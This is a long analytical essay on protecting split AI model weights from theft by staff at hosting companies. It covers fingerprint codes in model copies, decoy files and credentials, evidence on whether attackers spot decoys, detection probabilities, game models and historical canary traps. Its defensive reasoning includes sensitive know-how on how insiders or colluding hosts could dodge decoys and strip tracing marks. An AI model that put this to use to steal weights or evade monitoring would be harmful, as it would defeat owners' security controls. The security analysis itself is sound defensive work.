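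Newer systems use Tardos codes, which hold a suspect's matches with rare marks against them more than matches with common ones. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, apply them to image classifiers. The owner prepares a set of unusual images and teaches each copy to give its own secret sequence of labels for them. To trace a leak, the owner shows the images to the suspect model and compares its labels with each recipient's sequence. If the owner assigned a label with probability p and the suspect model gives that label, each recipient's score changes by

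+√((1 − p)/p) if their copy has the same label, and −√(p/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

For a label that the owner gives to 10% of copies, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient gains nothing on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0), while a guilty one gains points steadily. If several recipients collude, the code should still identify at least one of them, as long as the combined model gives each image a label from one of their copies.

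Neural networks don't reliably meet that condition. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues averaged two copies of a classifier that they had marked in a simpler way. The result still did its main task well but no longer produced most of the secret labels. BlackCATT therefore trains the copies to withstand collusion and adjusts the images during training. One person can also collude alone by posing as two recipients.

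*ZK-Trace* shows that tracing can work well on a small scale. Karim and colleagues simulated ten monitoring stations that share a classifier for detecting interference with satellite navigation, and gave each station's copy its own Tardos code. With a limit of one false accusation in 1,000 investigations, they correctly traced all 160 unmixed copies and 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies, without accusing an innocent station. One version of the mark also survived distillation when the new model imitated the old one's internal features, but not when it imitated only the answers. That version lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 6.1 percentage points, which would be a large loss for a frontier model.

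An owner can train each copy of a language model to give unusual answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of performance. The answers are plausible enough not to distort the model much, but rare enough that other models seldom give them. The researchers propose giving different pairs to each company that hosts the model, so that the owner can ask a suspicious service the secret questions and trace which company's copy it is running.

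The number of pairs matters because each test may reveal a question, which a dishonest host can then block. Colluding hosts can also compare their copies' answers and suppress any that differ, leaving only the pairs their copies have in common. If the owner put each pair into a random half of the copies, three colluding hosts would have about an eighth of the pairs in common, which is around 3,000 of 24,576 but only 12 of 100. The owner could identify the colluding hosts because each of their copies would contain all the surviving pairs, while an innocent host's copy would contain about half. Nasery and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that resisting collusion requires many pairs.

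Unlike these recipients, no weight host has a usable copy alone. The developer would train a separate model on the questions for each sharing, or for each pair of hosts with its own additive sharing, and the answers would identify that sharing or pair. Elaborate codes seem less necessary when the developer can inspect the weights, since a random pattern across a billion weights can survive the averaging of several copies. They are more useful when the developer can only ask the model questions and has a few hundred answers to work with.

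### From a mark to a culprit

Even a clear match leaves the developer with several suspects. In *Data Leakage Detection* (2011), Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed a way to estimate how likely it is that each recipient of some data leaked it. Their model assumes that each leaked item came either from one of the recipients who had it, all equally likely, or from someone who guessed it or found it elsewhere, with probability p. The probability that a recipient leaked at least one item is then

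1 − the product of (1 − (1 − p)/n) over the leaked items they had,

where n is the number of recipients who had each item.

Suppose two documents leak together with a model, and each has a 20% chance of having come from somewhere other than the hosts. Hosts A and B both had the first document, but only A had the second. If A and B are equally likely to have leaked the first document, each has a 40% chance of having leaked it. A has an 80% chance of having leaked the second. If the two leaks are independent, the probability that A leaked at least one document is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 88%, compared with 40% for B. The developer can distinguish the hosts more clearly by giving them sets of documents that overlap as little as possible.

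The formula treats every item as a separate leak, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten documents leak and both hosts had all of them, it gives each host a 99.4% probability of guilt. But a thief probably takes all ten at once from one place, so after the first document, the other nine add little evidence about which host was responsible.

For marked weights, p is practically zero, because nobody could guess a pattern across a billion weights. It is harder to decide who had the marked copy. If the mark identifies hosts A and B, the suspects include their administrators, anyone who could read both disks and any intruder who broke into both. The developer is also a suspect, because it made the marks and has the original weights. The model by Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina doesn't treat the distributor as a suspect, but a host accused of theft would be foolish to leave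 the developer out.

Karim and colleagues state that their system can't distinguish a leak by the recipient of a copy from a leak by the server that issued that copy. A dishonest employee of the developer could add the mark for hosts A and B to the original weights and publish the result. An outsider who stole the weights and the list of marks from the developer could do the same, as could a developer that wanted to escape its contract with a host, although publishing its own model would be expensive.

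The developer can reduce suspicion by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of its marks with an outside party before it sends out the shares. *ZK-Trace* uses a similar commitment to stop the issuer from changing the marks after a leak to suit an accusation, but a commitment doesn't show who leaked the copy.

The developer could also have two auditors add the marks, so that it never learns them itself. One auditor would receive host A's share, add a secret mark and pass it on, and the second would do the same for host B. Each auditor would see only one random-looking share and so learn nothing about the weights. The hosts would store the marked shares but couldn't separate out the marks. A stolen model with both marks could then not have come from the developer's own copy of the weights. It could still have come from an employee of the developer with access to both hosts. Each auditor would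 also be one more party able to copy a share.

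## Can a capable insider tell the decoys from the real files?

A mark works even against people who know the system well, because it is inside the file they have to take. A decoy share, fake login or planted document is a separate item that a thief can leave alone, so it works only if the thief mistakes it for something real. In 2009, Bowen and colleagues sorted insiders into four levels by what they can use to avoid that mistake. The last column of the table matches each level to someone at host A.

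| Level | What the insider can use | At host A |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Whatever they notice at first glance | A masquerader in a hurry |
| Medium | Outside evidence, such as a directory that shows whether a person named in a document exists | A patient masquerader, or an employee from another team |
| High | The most advanced tools, and colleagues who know the organisation | An employee who works on the model |
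| Highly privileged | Sophisticated tools, and enough access to analyse, disable or avoid the decoys | The host's administrator |

Bowen and colleagues aimed their beacon documents at the low level. They thought that perhaps only a perfect decoy, one nobody can tell from a real document, would fool the high level. They considered the highly privileged insider probably the most dangerous, and called fooling that person an open problem. Later experiments have mostly tested people who had never seen the system, so there is good evidence about masqueraders but very little about administrators.

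### Contents, surroundings and inside information

A thief can recognise a decoy from its contents, from its surroundings and history, or because someone told them about it.

The contents of a decoy share don't reveal that it is a decoy, since a real share also consists of random numbers. Other decoys are easier to recognise. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a plan for combining several layers of deception, describes three kinds of sign that researchers have used to identify decoys: default settings, traces of the alarm mechanism, and missing features. None of these applies to a file of random numbers, which has no settings, built-in alarm or features.

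An administrator would know which file was the decoy from its surroundings, even if its contents were flawless. Suppose host A stores two eight-terabyte files, only one of which is real. The serving program opened the real file when it last started, but nothing has opened the decoy since the developer put it there. The program's configuration names the real file, and the instructions for restarting the service probably do too. The administrator wouldn't have to investigate any of this, because they may have set up much of it themselves.

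The developer could give the decoy a history by making the serving program read both files, but this would weaken the alarm. A honeytoken works because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, and if the program opens the decoy every time it starts, a monitor can no longer treat every opening as suspicious. The administrator could also see that only one file's numbers enter the calculations. The hosts could hide that by calculating with both files and using a secret-shared switch, a 0 or 1 that neither host can read, to keep only the right result. This would at least double the work in a system that can already take minutes to produce one token. It would also achieve little, because the administrator could copy both files and their share of the switch without knowing which file was real.

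It is easier to give a history to a fake login than to a decoy share. Host A's backup program could use the planted key every night to upload a small encrypted file to the developer's decoy store, so the administrator would see a key in regular use. The alarm would have to ignore these uploads, but it could still respond when a thief tries to list or download the store's files to find out what it contains. The developer can't separate innocent from suspicious use of a share in this way, because the serving program and the thief both read it.

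Finally, someone may tell the thief about the decoys. For example, an employee at host B has to create the fake account there and may mention it to a colleague. Like Juels, Bowen and colleagues want decoys to fool even a thief who knows that they exist. If the developer keeps the only list of planted items and changes the items regularly, an administrator may know that some logins are fake without knowing which.

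### First impressions

Researchers have little data on real thefts by insiders, so experiments rely on volunteers. Ben Salem and Stolfo explain in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* that very few organisations admit to such attacks, because of legal liability and the possible effect on their market value.

In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), the same two researchers tested decoys against volunteers playing masqueraders. They put decoy documents among the files on a user's computer, and a sensor reported any attempt to read, copy or compress one. The decoys exposed every masquerader within ten minutes, and more than 40% within the first minute.

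This is an excellent result against a stranger searching someone else's files. But like the decoys of Voris and colleagues, the method relies on owners knowing their files better than intruders do, and the administrator of a weight host knows the files as an owner does. Decoys are also usually required not to disturb legitimate users, and the better a decoy meets that requirement, the less likely it is to catch a legitimate user who steals.

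*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people recognise a trap when they know there may be one. The study showed 35 security professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions up to 174 screens of text, such as file lists and web traffic records. Participants could mark any line as something they would attack or as a suspected trap. They chose to attack the trap in 37% of answers to screens that contained one, and recognised it in 15%. They also reported a trap in 9% of answers to ordinary screens.

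The choice of name made a large difference. When a list of files included "passwords.txt", 46% of answers marked it for attack and 49% marked it as a trap. Names containing "backup" or "config" aroused less suspicion than names containing "key" or "password", which is encouraging for a developer who wants to hide a fake key in a backup configuration file. But a name can also be too dull to attract interest. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) reports, from a small informal check, that storage folders with placeholder names and obviously fake contents attracted much less interest than plausible ones.

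People are also suspicious of real things that look odd. In *Honeyquest*, a joke about a "penguin-powered server" in a real website's technical headers tied with one of the decoys for drawing the most suspicion. In an older experiment that Kahlhofer and colleagues cite, participants saw a genuine list of files beside a fake one and had to choose the genuine one. Only 53.6% got it right, barely better than chance.

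None of these participants knew the systems they were judging. One *Honeyquest* screen lists the files of a user called elsa, including a decoy named "keys.json". Participants saw only each file's name, size, date and permissions, and typically spent 19 seconds on a screen. Elsa would have known that she never created "keys.json".

### What an employee can check

An employee who isn't an administrator knows the workplace but may not know every file. In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed decoys that such employees would recognise immediately but masqueraders would not. The defender writes documents in a language the organisation doesn't use, leaving a few tempting names in English. Staff ignore these documents, but a masquerader has to copy one elsewhere to translate it, and copying a document is a clearer sign of theft than opening it.

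To test whether a thief could still find the original article and so expose a document as a fake, the researchers ran excerpts from five web articles through an online translator. They used up to five languages in a row, then translated the excerpts back into English. The longest passage that matched the original averaged 12% of its length after one translation and 7% after two. A single translation removed two of the articles from Google's results for their first sentence, but an article about the Stuxnet computer worm stayed in the top five after every round. A professor of Hebrew gave the Hebrew versions an average of 4 or 5 out of 10 for intelligibility.

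This study involved no attackers, so it shows how translation changes a text but not whether anyone would steal the translation. Even if the method works perfectly, it can't catch an employee who knows which languages colleagues use. Voris and colleagues say that careful "traitors", meaning people who abuse their own access, are "extremely difficult to deal with from a purely technological standpoint".

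The volunteers who most resembled insiders were students in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* (Shabtai and colleagues, 2016). According to Landsborough and colleagues, the students played bankers deciding on loan applications. They earned a commission on each loan they approved for the bank, and a larger one if they misused the data by sending the customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake applications that promised large commissions. When fakes made up 20% of the list, they led to the detection of every loan the students sent elsewhere.

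Like real employees, these students were allowed to read every application and had to read them to do their job, so they couldn't avoid the fakes by staying away from unfamiliar files, as an intruder might. In a separate experiment with invented personal profiles, Shabtai and colleagues found that users struggled to tell the fakes from genuine records.

The students still knew less than a banker would, because they had never dealt with the customers before and had no colleague who might remember them. They also earned a commission on every loan they sent elsewhere, so they had a reason to keep going, and each referral was another chance to pick a fake. But a host's employee who copies a share needs to choose correctly only once. The result therefore applies much better to a database of many similar records, such as customer accounts, than to a folder with one valuable file.

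### Decoys written by machines

An employee can check a decoy against what they know, so realistic details help, and software can now produce these easily. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) used language models to produce seven types of decoy, including invoices, log files and configuration files. They tried 210 versions of the prompt and measured the quality of two types, fake passwords and robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that search engines should skip.

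An existing program that tries to pick out the real password from among the fakes succeeded 15.15% of the time against fakes from GPT-3.5, compared with 29.29% for the original honeyword methods of Juels and Rivest. Random guessing from a list of 20 would succeed 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and current ones could probably do better. But the test measures only whether the passwords look right. It doesn't include an attacker who knows the user, or one who can see which password the user types.

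*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) addresses the surroundings more directly. Its generator, which uses fixed rules instead of a language model, takes a description of an organisation and works details such as its web domain, service names and database type into fake credentials. For instance, a cloud key for an invented payments company comes with an account name that refers to one of the company's services.

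Weinberg generated 32 credentials this way, one of each of eight types for each of four invented organisations, and compared them with 32 from generic templates. Three scanners flagged an average of 13% of the tailored credentials and 39.1% of the generic ones.

These figures are weaker evidence about real attackers than they seem. The scanners were simple simulations that Weinberg wrote, not the tools attackers use. One looks for stock phrases such as "example.com", and another penalises credentials that don't mention the organisation. The generator removes stock phrases and adds the organisation's details, so it was almost certain to do well. *PHANTOM* also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. A formula scored each credential, mostly on the same kinds of features, and any credential above a threshold counted as having fooled a human. Weinberg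 acknowledges that a study with real security professionals would strengthen this part.

The test did not include an insider. A masquerader might believe that a key naming the payments service is real, but an engineer who maintains that service could check whether the account exists and would probably know whether any program used it. Extra detail can even make a decoy easier to recognise, because it adds claims about the company that could be wrong, which a generic key doesn't contain. Weinberg notes that the descriptions don't update automatically when a company renames its services or reorganises its teams. The people who renamed a service might therefore spot a decoy key that uses the old name, even if it looked fine to a stranger.

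Such a generator could be useful to a developer with weight hosts for saved connections and backup settings, which need believable names, but not for decoy shares.

### Professional testers with a warning

The best controlled evidence about capable attackers comes from professional penetration testers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results from an experiment described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues). Each tester spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real machines. About half of the copies also contained 50 decoy machines, which responded to scans much like real machines but could not be compromised. The researchers warned some testers in both groups that there might be deception on the network.

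| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Alerts for a well-known attack on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Minutes until the first decoy alert (average) | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alerts of all kinds (average) | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

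Testers who received the warning set off the first alert sooner and caused more alerts overall, most of them by scanning. They also launched the fewest well-known attacks on real machines. Some seem to have searched for the decoys, and one thought afterwards that this had wasted a lot of time. Every tester who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys.

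Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. That is fair for alarms that go off when someone scans or opens a decoy. But the bottom row of the table shows that the warning halved the number of testers who tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers count this as a success because it shows that the testers made less progress. However, a developer whose alarm goes off only at the login could miss half of the thieves it would otherwise have caught. The exact proportion may not carry over, since logging in to a decoy machine isn't quite the same as using a stolen key. Still, a developer might reasonably publicise its monitored folders and keep quiet about its planted logins.

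The testers had the tools of an attacker at Bowen and colleagues' high level, with more than 600 security programs on their machines, but they had never seen the network before and had no colleagues who knew the organisation. They were asked to imagine that they were a hostile group with an initial foothold, which makes them masqueraders. They had only a day, though more than half of them said that such a job normally takes a week or longer. Nobody faced consequences for setting off an alarm, and the researchers expect real attackers to try harder to avoid the decoys.

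### Do known decoys deter or delay?

Some researchers argue that a decoy can be useful even after it is recognised. If thieves know that a system contains decoys, they may waste time on them, distrust real files or give up. The tester who identified some of the decoys described this effect: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Other studies support at least part of this argument. In *Honeyquest*, adding a trap to a screen with a genuine weakness made participants 22% less likely to mark the weakness for attack, even though they knew traps were present. Most of the clear evidence came from two of the five traps. According to Kahlhofer and colleagues, a web application experiment in *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) also suggests that telling attackers about decoys deters them.

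In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues asked participants to get specific information out of a network, a task closer to stealing weights. Deceptive responses from the machines were effective at preventing participants from completing the task, and left them more confused and surprised. Landsborough and colleagues write that sophisticated attackers tend to avoid a system they suspect is a trap, and propose making real systems look like decoys to keep attackers away.

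The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In the study by Shabtai and colleagues, some users were told in advance that the database contained honeytokens and that someone would be monitoring them. To the researchers' surprise, these users behaved no differently from the others. In the Tularosa experiment, testers who were warned about decoys but faced none launched almost as many well-known attacks as testers who weren't warned, although a few of the warned testers blamed their failures on decoys that didn't exist.

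The two results may have a common explanation. The Tularosa decoys obstructed the testers whether or not anyone believed in them, because half of the machines on the network were impossible to break into. The warning then gave the testers a reason to spend time on the problem. Shabtai and colleagues' fakes didn't obstruct anyone, so a warning could work only by making people afraid of getting caught, and people in an experiment have little to fear. An employee who could go to prison might react differently. One reassuring result is that the warning apparently didn't help users avoid the fakes.

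Decoys don't help much against an administrator who needs one file and knows which one it is. The decoys in these experiments delayed people who were searching, and the administrator of host A doesn't need to search. In Gans's model, an intruder may have to spend resources to find out whether a key is fake, but the administrator already knows from doing the job. Making the real share look like a decoy wouldn't work either, because the administrator would still know which file is real.

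No published experiment appears to have tested decoys against a system's own administrator. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023), a review of ways to hinder attackers who are exploring a system, states that the effectiveness of such measures against insiders "is not measured yet" and that insiders probably know about them. In *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues reported that, in their experience, detectors working alone were often easy to identify and avoid, so they combined decoys with monitoring of users and the network. At a weight host, however, the administrator may control those monitors too.

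Fear of detection could still deter the administrator, but only if it applied to stealing the genuine share. A warning that every share carries a secret mark is harder to dismiss than a warning about decoys, because the thief can't choose an unmarked file. That warning would probably worry someone who planned to sell the model, since a buyer might publish it, but there is much less reason to worry when copying the share for a spy agency that will run the model in private.

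An administrator acting alone is also at a disadvantage on the second host. Host A's administrator needs a share from host B, but doesn't know which folders matter there, which accounts anyone uses or what the staff would find odd. Technical skill may not make up for this, since nearly all the professional testers failed to recognise a single decoy. The developer should therefore design host B's decoys with host A's administrator in mind, and keep the details from everyone at host A. This protection fails if host B's administrator joins the theft, because each administrator can then copy the right file on their own host.

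## How many decoys are needed, and what does silence prove?

Even a thief who can't recognise decoys may miss them all by luck. Suppose host A has a project folder with 1,000 files, 20 of them decoys, and copying a decoy always sets off an alarm. A thief copies 100 files at random. The chance of missing the first decoy is 900/1,000. If the thief misses it, the chance of also missing the second is 899/999, and so on down to 881/981 for the twentieth. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives about a 12% chance of missing every decoy, so the alarm goes off about 88% of the time.

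With N files, D decoys and n files copied, the chance of escape is roughly

(1 − n/N)ᴰ.

If the thief recognises each decoy with probability r and leaves it behind, this becomes

(1 − (1 − r) × n/N)ᴰ.

When r is 0.9, the thief has a 1% chance of taking any particular decoy and an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of avoiding all 20. At the 15% recognition rate in *Honeyquest*, the chance of avoiding all 20 would be about 17%. A thief who knows which file is the share and takes only that one always avoids the decoys, however many there are.

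The developer needs 29 decoys for a 95% chance of an alarm if the thief recognises none of them, and about 300 if the thief recognises nine in ten. Three hundred decoys in a folder of 1,000 files would hinder everyone who uses the folder.

Even 300 may be too few, because the formula assumes that recognising one decoy doesn't help with the next. Suppose all the decoys have the same creation date, nine thieves in ten notice this, and the tenth recognises nothing. Thieves then escape 91% of the time, and adding decoys can't bring that below 90%. Fake victims who waste scammers' time have the same weakness. Adding more of them helps only if they survive the scammers' early screening, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026).

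Some thieves want only one item, such as a login. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, plant fake credentials among the real ones that an AI agent can see. If there are m real credentials and k fakes, and a thief picks one at random, the chance of an alarm is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the alarm fails to notice a stolen fake. If the alarm misses one fake in ten, no number of fakes can raise this chance above 90%. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the first factor can collapse if something shows the thief which credential a real tool uses, and they treat that as a mistake in setting up the system. A weight host can't avoid this mistake, because its serving program has to open the real share.

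Host A's administrator therefore escapes detection on host A. If they then search host B in the same way as the first thief, their chance of escaping detection on both hosts is 100% × 12%, or 12%.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will steal from the folder this year. In 10,000 such years there would be 500 thefts. If thieves escape 12% of the time, 60 of the thefts cause no alarm, and neither do the 9,500 years without a theft. The chance that a silent year contained a theft is therefore 60/9,560, or 0.6%. For a prior probability p and an escape rate e, the formula is

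P(theft | no alarm) = pe / (pe + 1 − p).

False alarms don't affect this result if they are equally likely in years with and without a theft. The last column of the table assumes the same 5% risk every year and at most one theft a year.

| What the thief does | Chance of escape | Chance of a theft in one silent year | Chance of at least one theft in ten silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 100 files at random | 12% | 0.6% | 6% |
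| Does the same but recognises nine decoys in ten | 82% | 4.1% | 34% |
| Takes only the share file | 100% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, silence gives no evidence about whether a theft happened. The 40% is the chance of at least one theft in ten years, which the developer could have calculated without planting any decoys.

A developer doesn't know which kind of thief to expect. If half of all thieves copy files at random and half take only the real share, a silent year lowers the chance that a theft occurred from 5% to 2.9%. If one did occur, the chance that the thief knew which file to take is 89%, up from 50%.

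### When an intruder can check first

These calculations treat the thief's behaviour as fixed, but a thief who suspects decoys can also give up or check an item before using it. Gans models this choice for fake access keys. The defender wants many fakes, but not so many that the intruder gives up. However, the mix of real and fake keys that leaves an intruder just willing to try one also makes checking most attractive.

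In an example with invented numbers, an intruder gains 30 from a real key and loses 10 by trying a fake one. An intruder who can check keys perfectly uses only the real ones.

| Share of fakes | Average gain from trying a key unchecked | Average gain with a free check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 75% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | −6, so the intruder walks away | 3 | 3 |

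Suppose 100 intruders each find one key, and 75 of the keys are fake. If they all try their keys, the defender gets 75 alarms and suffers 25 break-ins. If a silent check costs 4 and is worth 7.5, they all check first. The defender then gets no alarms and still suffers 25 break-ins.

To stop intruders from checking, the defender has to reduce the fakes to 40%, where a check saves an intruder only 4 on average. That gives 40 alarms, and each intruder now gains an average of 14 instead of nothing. If the check cost more than 7.5, the defender could keep the 75% mix.

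Host A's administrator can do the check with no effort, so no mix of decoys on host A would work. Outsiders can sometimes check easily too. *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots and language models, mentions ready-made scripts that identify common honeypots.

The 75% mix has another weakness. An intruder who gains nothing by trying a key might just as well leave, and the defender gets its 75 alarms only if every intruder chooses to try. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, criticise models that settle such ties in the defender's favour. Their attacker chooses each option with a probability proportional to

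exp(λU),

where U is the option's value to the attacker and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. Options of equal value are then equally likely.

If λ is 1 in the example, only half of the intruders try their keys at 75% fakes, which gives about 38 alarms. At 70% fakes, trying a key is worth 2, so 88% of them try, and removing a few decoys has raised the number of alarms to about 62. Rahman and colleagues simulated attacks on two networks, including 144 cases in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. Planning for the less predictable attacker improved the defender's results by 46% to 175%.

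### Earlier games of bluff

Older models mostly ask when decoys will make an attacker leave. Many of them are signalling games, in which one player knows something, sends a signal about it, and the other player decides how to act. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, adapted one that Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu published in 2011. The defender can present real machines as honeypots and honeypots as real machines, and the attacker chooses whether to attack each one. Attacking a real machine earns the attacker 15, and attacking a honeypot costs 22. If the defender's descriptions reveal nothing, the attacker should leave once the share of honeypots exceeds

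15 / (15 + 22), or about 41%.

This is the same break-even calculation as in the key example. The defender in this game does far better just above the break-even point than just below it, because the attacker switches from attacking everything to attacking nothing. A developer who relies on alarms would rather be just below it, since an intruder who leaves doesn't trigger one.

Pawlick and Zhu then model an attacker who spots 80% of disguises but also wrongly suspects half of the machines the defender describes truthfully. This detection ability hurts the defender on a network with 50% honeypots, because an attacker who would have stayed away now attacks, but it helps the defender when 30% to 40% are honeypots, because an attacker who would have attacked everything now leaves some real machines alone.

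In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, the same researchers (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) explore this further with a better detector. It spots 90% of disguises and wrongly flags 30% of undisguised machines. If all the honeypots are disguised as real machines, a warning therefore triples the odds that a machine is a honeypot. When 15% of the machines are honeypots, a warning raises the probability to 35%, which is still below the 41% threshold, so the attacker ignores it. When 25% are honeypots, a warning raises it to 50%, and the attacker should withdraw. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every clue, because clues can deter attackers. Deterrence is of little help, though, to a developer who wants to learn about a theft.

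A host's administrator can always tell which machines are honeypots. An attacker with this ability attacks every real machine and no honeypots, so the defender's disguises make no difference.

A thief who wants the model badly enough is also hard to deter. If the prize in Pawlick and Zhu's game were worth 1,000 instead of 15, the attacker would keep going until 98% of the machines were honeypots. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) likewise says that decoys can delay attackers on a mission and provide intelligence about them, but not deter them. *Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) proves more generally that deception can reduce an attacker's expected gain, but only a rule that blocks a necessary step can guarantee that the attack fails.

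The exact percentages shouldn't guide purchases because they depend on the payoffs assumed in each game. If Pawlick and Zhu's attacker lost 5 instead of 22 by hitting a honeypot, the threshold would be 75%. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticises these games for using arbitrary payoffs with no link to measured financial losses.

### Testing decoys with staged thefts

All of these formulas need a detection rate, and there is no standard way to find one. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) write in *Beyond Guesswork* that basic methods for measuring how well deception works remain underdeveloped. A developer could measure the rate directly by splitting a public model, storing its shares on the hosts in the same way as the real ones, and paying testers to try to recover the model without setting off an alarm.

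The developer should measure separately how often testers touch a decoy and how often touching one produces an alert. The alert rate is easy to test, since a script can try each planted key every month from an unfamiliar address. Without this test, silence may also mean that the alarm is broken. If there is a 10% chance of that, the 0.6% in the first row of the table rises to 1.1%.

The first measurement takes many tests. If the decoys catch all 20 testers, the true escape rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 catches in a row would happen about 5% of the time. If two of the 20 escape, the upper limit rises to 28%. Showing that fewer than 1% of thieves escape would take about 300 tests without a miss.

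AI agents could make that many tests affordable. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models playing attackers with those of 47 human testers. A developer could also ask the agents to explain their decisions, to learn which clues to remove. In *Rouxii* (2026), an AI tester has to name the signs that gave each honeypot away, and the researchers mark any verdict without such evidence as unsupported.

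If the developer warns the testers about decoys, it also needs a group that gets the warning but no decoys. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, a warning reduced the number of real flaws an agent found even in code without decoys. Without that comparison group, the developer might attribute the warning's effect to the decoys.

It is harder to find testers who resemble the thief. Hired professionals and AI agents can stand in for masqueraders, but to learn about administrators, the developer would have to invite the hosts' own administrators to try, perhaps with a bonus for anyone who succeeds. They would probably succeed on their own host, so it is more useful to measure how often they get caught on someone else's. The developer should report the rates for outsiders and administrators separately. If it catches all 18 outsiders and neither of two administrators, the overall rate of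 90% is wrong for both groups. It should also replace the decoys after the test, because the administrators will know what to look for.

### When the suspect is a partner

A developer can quietly investigate an alarm on its own machines and drop the matter if it was an accident. If the alarm comes from host B, which another company runs, the developer has to ask that company for its logs and may have to explain that it planted decoys there.

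No one appears to have published an estimate of how much harm a false alarm would do in this situation. The host might refuse more planted files, or it might end the contract, which under additive sharing would stop the model until the developer found another host.

Suppose each host has a 5% chance of a theft in a given year and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the decoys catch 88% of thieves. If an alarm goes off, the chance that a theft occurred is then only 32%. With three hosts and no thefts, there would be at least one false alarm in about 27% of years.

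How the developer should respond depends on what a mistake would cost. If a response costs C when the host is innocent and saves B when there really was a theft, it is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above

C / (C + B).

If re-splitting the weights costs 1 and could save 99, the developer should do it at any probability above 1%. If ending the contract costs 60 when the host is innocent and saves 40 when it is guilty, the developer should wait until it is more than 60% sure. At 32%, it should re-split the weights and keep the host. A second alarm from a separate, equally reliable and independent set of decoys would raise the probability to 81%.

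Re-splitting the weights also lets the developer respond to an alarm without accusing anyone. If the developer already re-splits them at irregular intervals, neither the host nor a thief who works there can tell that an alarm prompted a particular re-split. Asking for logs is harder to disguise, so the contract should allow for routine log requests from the start.

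## How have canary traps performed in past leak investigations?

Staged thefts can show how often hired testers set off an alarm, but real leak investigations are a better guide to how people behave when they could lose a job or go to prison. There appears to be no public case involving model weights, so the evidence comes from leaks of things such as films, gossip and company secrets. Most of the traps that worked caught someone who leaked repeatedly and whose leaks the investigator could see. Neither condition would hold for a thief who copies a share once and uses it in private.

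Intelligence services used canary traps long before the public had a name for them. Peter Wright, a former officer of Britain's security service MI5, described them in *Spycatcher* (1987) as standard practice. MI5 called them barium meals, after the drink that makes a patient's gut visible on an X-ray. The investigator feeds a false secret to one suspect and checks whether the other side acts on it.

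The term "canary trap" comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. Its hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report, so that each of the 96 numbered copies has its own combination. Four paragraphs would be plenty, since they give 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations. He makes the wording lurid so that reporters will quote it, since a paraphrase wouldn't identify the copy. He claims that quotations from two or three paragraphs will, but two wouldn't always be enough, because the 96 copies would share only 36 combinations.

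### Bait for a suspect

In August 1986 Cliff Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, discovered an intruder while investigating a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) that he watched for months, but the intruder rarely stayed connected long enough for anyone to trace the call. So in early 1987 Stoll invented a military network project and filled a directory with its paperwork. *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem et al., 2009) describes the files as bogus classified documents that contained non-sensitive government information. Stoll attached alarms to the files to alert him if anyone opened one.

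The intruder stayed online to read the files, and the German authorities traced him to Hanover. The files also gave a postal address for requesting further documents. About three months later, a stranger in Pittsburgh wrote to that address, which suggested that someone had passed the information on. The hacker had been selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1990, a German court convicted him and two others of espionage and gave them suspended sentences.

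Stoll had already found the break-in through accounting records, so the bait served to keep a known intruder connected rather than to detect one. It worked partly because Stoll controlled the machine that recorded the intruder's activity.

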